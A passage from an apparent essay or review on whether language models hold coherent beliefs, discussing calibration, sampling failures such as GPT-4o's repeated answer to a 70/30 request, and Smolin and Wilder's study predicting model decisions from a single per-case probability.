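The rain forecaster's repeated "yes" is not a probabilistic error, because nobody gave her a distribution to sample from. She makes no semantic error either if it rains on 70% of the days when she says 70%. GPT-4o was asked for a 70/30 split and gave the same answer 200 times. That is a clear probabilistic error whether or not the model has beliefs, and Hu and colleagues call it a gap between knowledge and behaviour.

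A model's predictions of its own answer frequencies don't quite fit any of the four kinds. The metacognitive kind comes closest, but it compares a model's self-assessment with its success, and a model can predict its own answers accurately even when most of them are wrong. The scheme would need another row to include these predictions, with the model's own output distribution as the target.

Hu and colleagues consider the objection that these problems have separate causes, such as gaps in knowledge or training that rewards a single best answer. They reply that separate fixes only treat the symptoms, because in every case the model fails to represent its own uncertainty accurately. This is a causal claim, although they describe their framework as diagnostic and not causal. It also fits the sampling experiments poorly. GPT-4o represented the 70/30 split well enough to describe it and failed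 only when it had to sample from it, so a better representation of uncertainty would not necessarily have helped.

### Does a model have one set of beliefs?

Both arguments depend on the model having a belief that the measurements can capture correctly or incorrectly. If a model's answers to differently worded questions have nothing in common, it makes little sense to ask which one expresses its belief.

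In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested this assumption with nine models. They gave each model 500 cases in each of three areas: whether a patient has kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. For each case, they asked 16 questions in separate calls. Three asked for a probability in some form, and the other 13 asked for a decision, such as whether to accept a bet or whether to act given how bad each kind of error would be.

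They then looked for a single number between 0 and 1 for each case that would predict all the answers. In their statistical model, a higher number must always make the corresponding decision more likely. Without this restriction, one number could encode any pattern of answers.

Smolin and Wilder estimated one number per case from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and using a second number per case brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, a single stated probability achieved over 90% of the predictive performance above chance.

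Like the rain forecaster, the stronger models also came closer to acting on a threshold, saying "no" nearly every time below some level of belief and "yes" nearly every time above it. So in capable models, answers that hardly vary from run to run can be a sign of coherent beliefs.

Weaker models were less predictable. Their decisions also depended on the wording, and they often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt presented the decision as a bet. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models still have degrees of belief, but don't necessarily hold them as probabilities. Pal and colleagues tested older models, which may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

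A sceptic can object that a single number might predict the answers even if they came from different believers. Suppose a different doctor answered each of the 16 questions about a patient. All the doctors would be more worried about an old patient with high blood pressure than about a young, healthy one, so one number per patient would predict their answers quite well. To show that the answers express the model's own belief, a researcher would need to show that the model's stated probabilities predict its decisions better than another model's probabilities do. Song and colleagues used the same control for self-prediction.

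Smolin and Wilder partly answer the objection with another experiment. They had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about each case five times, without naming a probability, and then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in a model's probabilities for the same case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Answers also generally predicted one another better when they followed the same reasoning. The facts of the case can't explain this, because they were the same each time.

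But this result also suggests that some beliefs are specific to a single run. Suppose a model's reasoning leads it to a 90% probability of rain in half of its runs and 40% in the other half. Its stated probabilities average 65%. When asked for a yes-or-no answer, it answers "yes" in the 90% runs and "no" in the 40% runs, so its answers split 50/50. The stated and output distributions differ by 15 percentage points, although the model is consistent within every run. To find out whether a mismatch has this cause, a researcher can save the reasoning from each run and ask for the probability and the yes-or-no answer in separate continuations of it.
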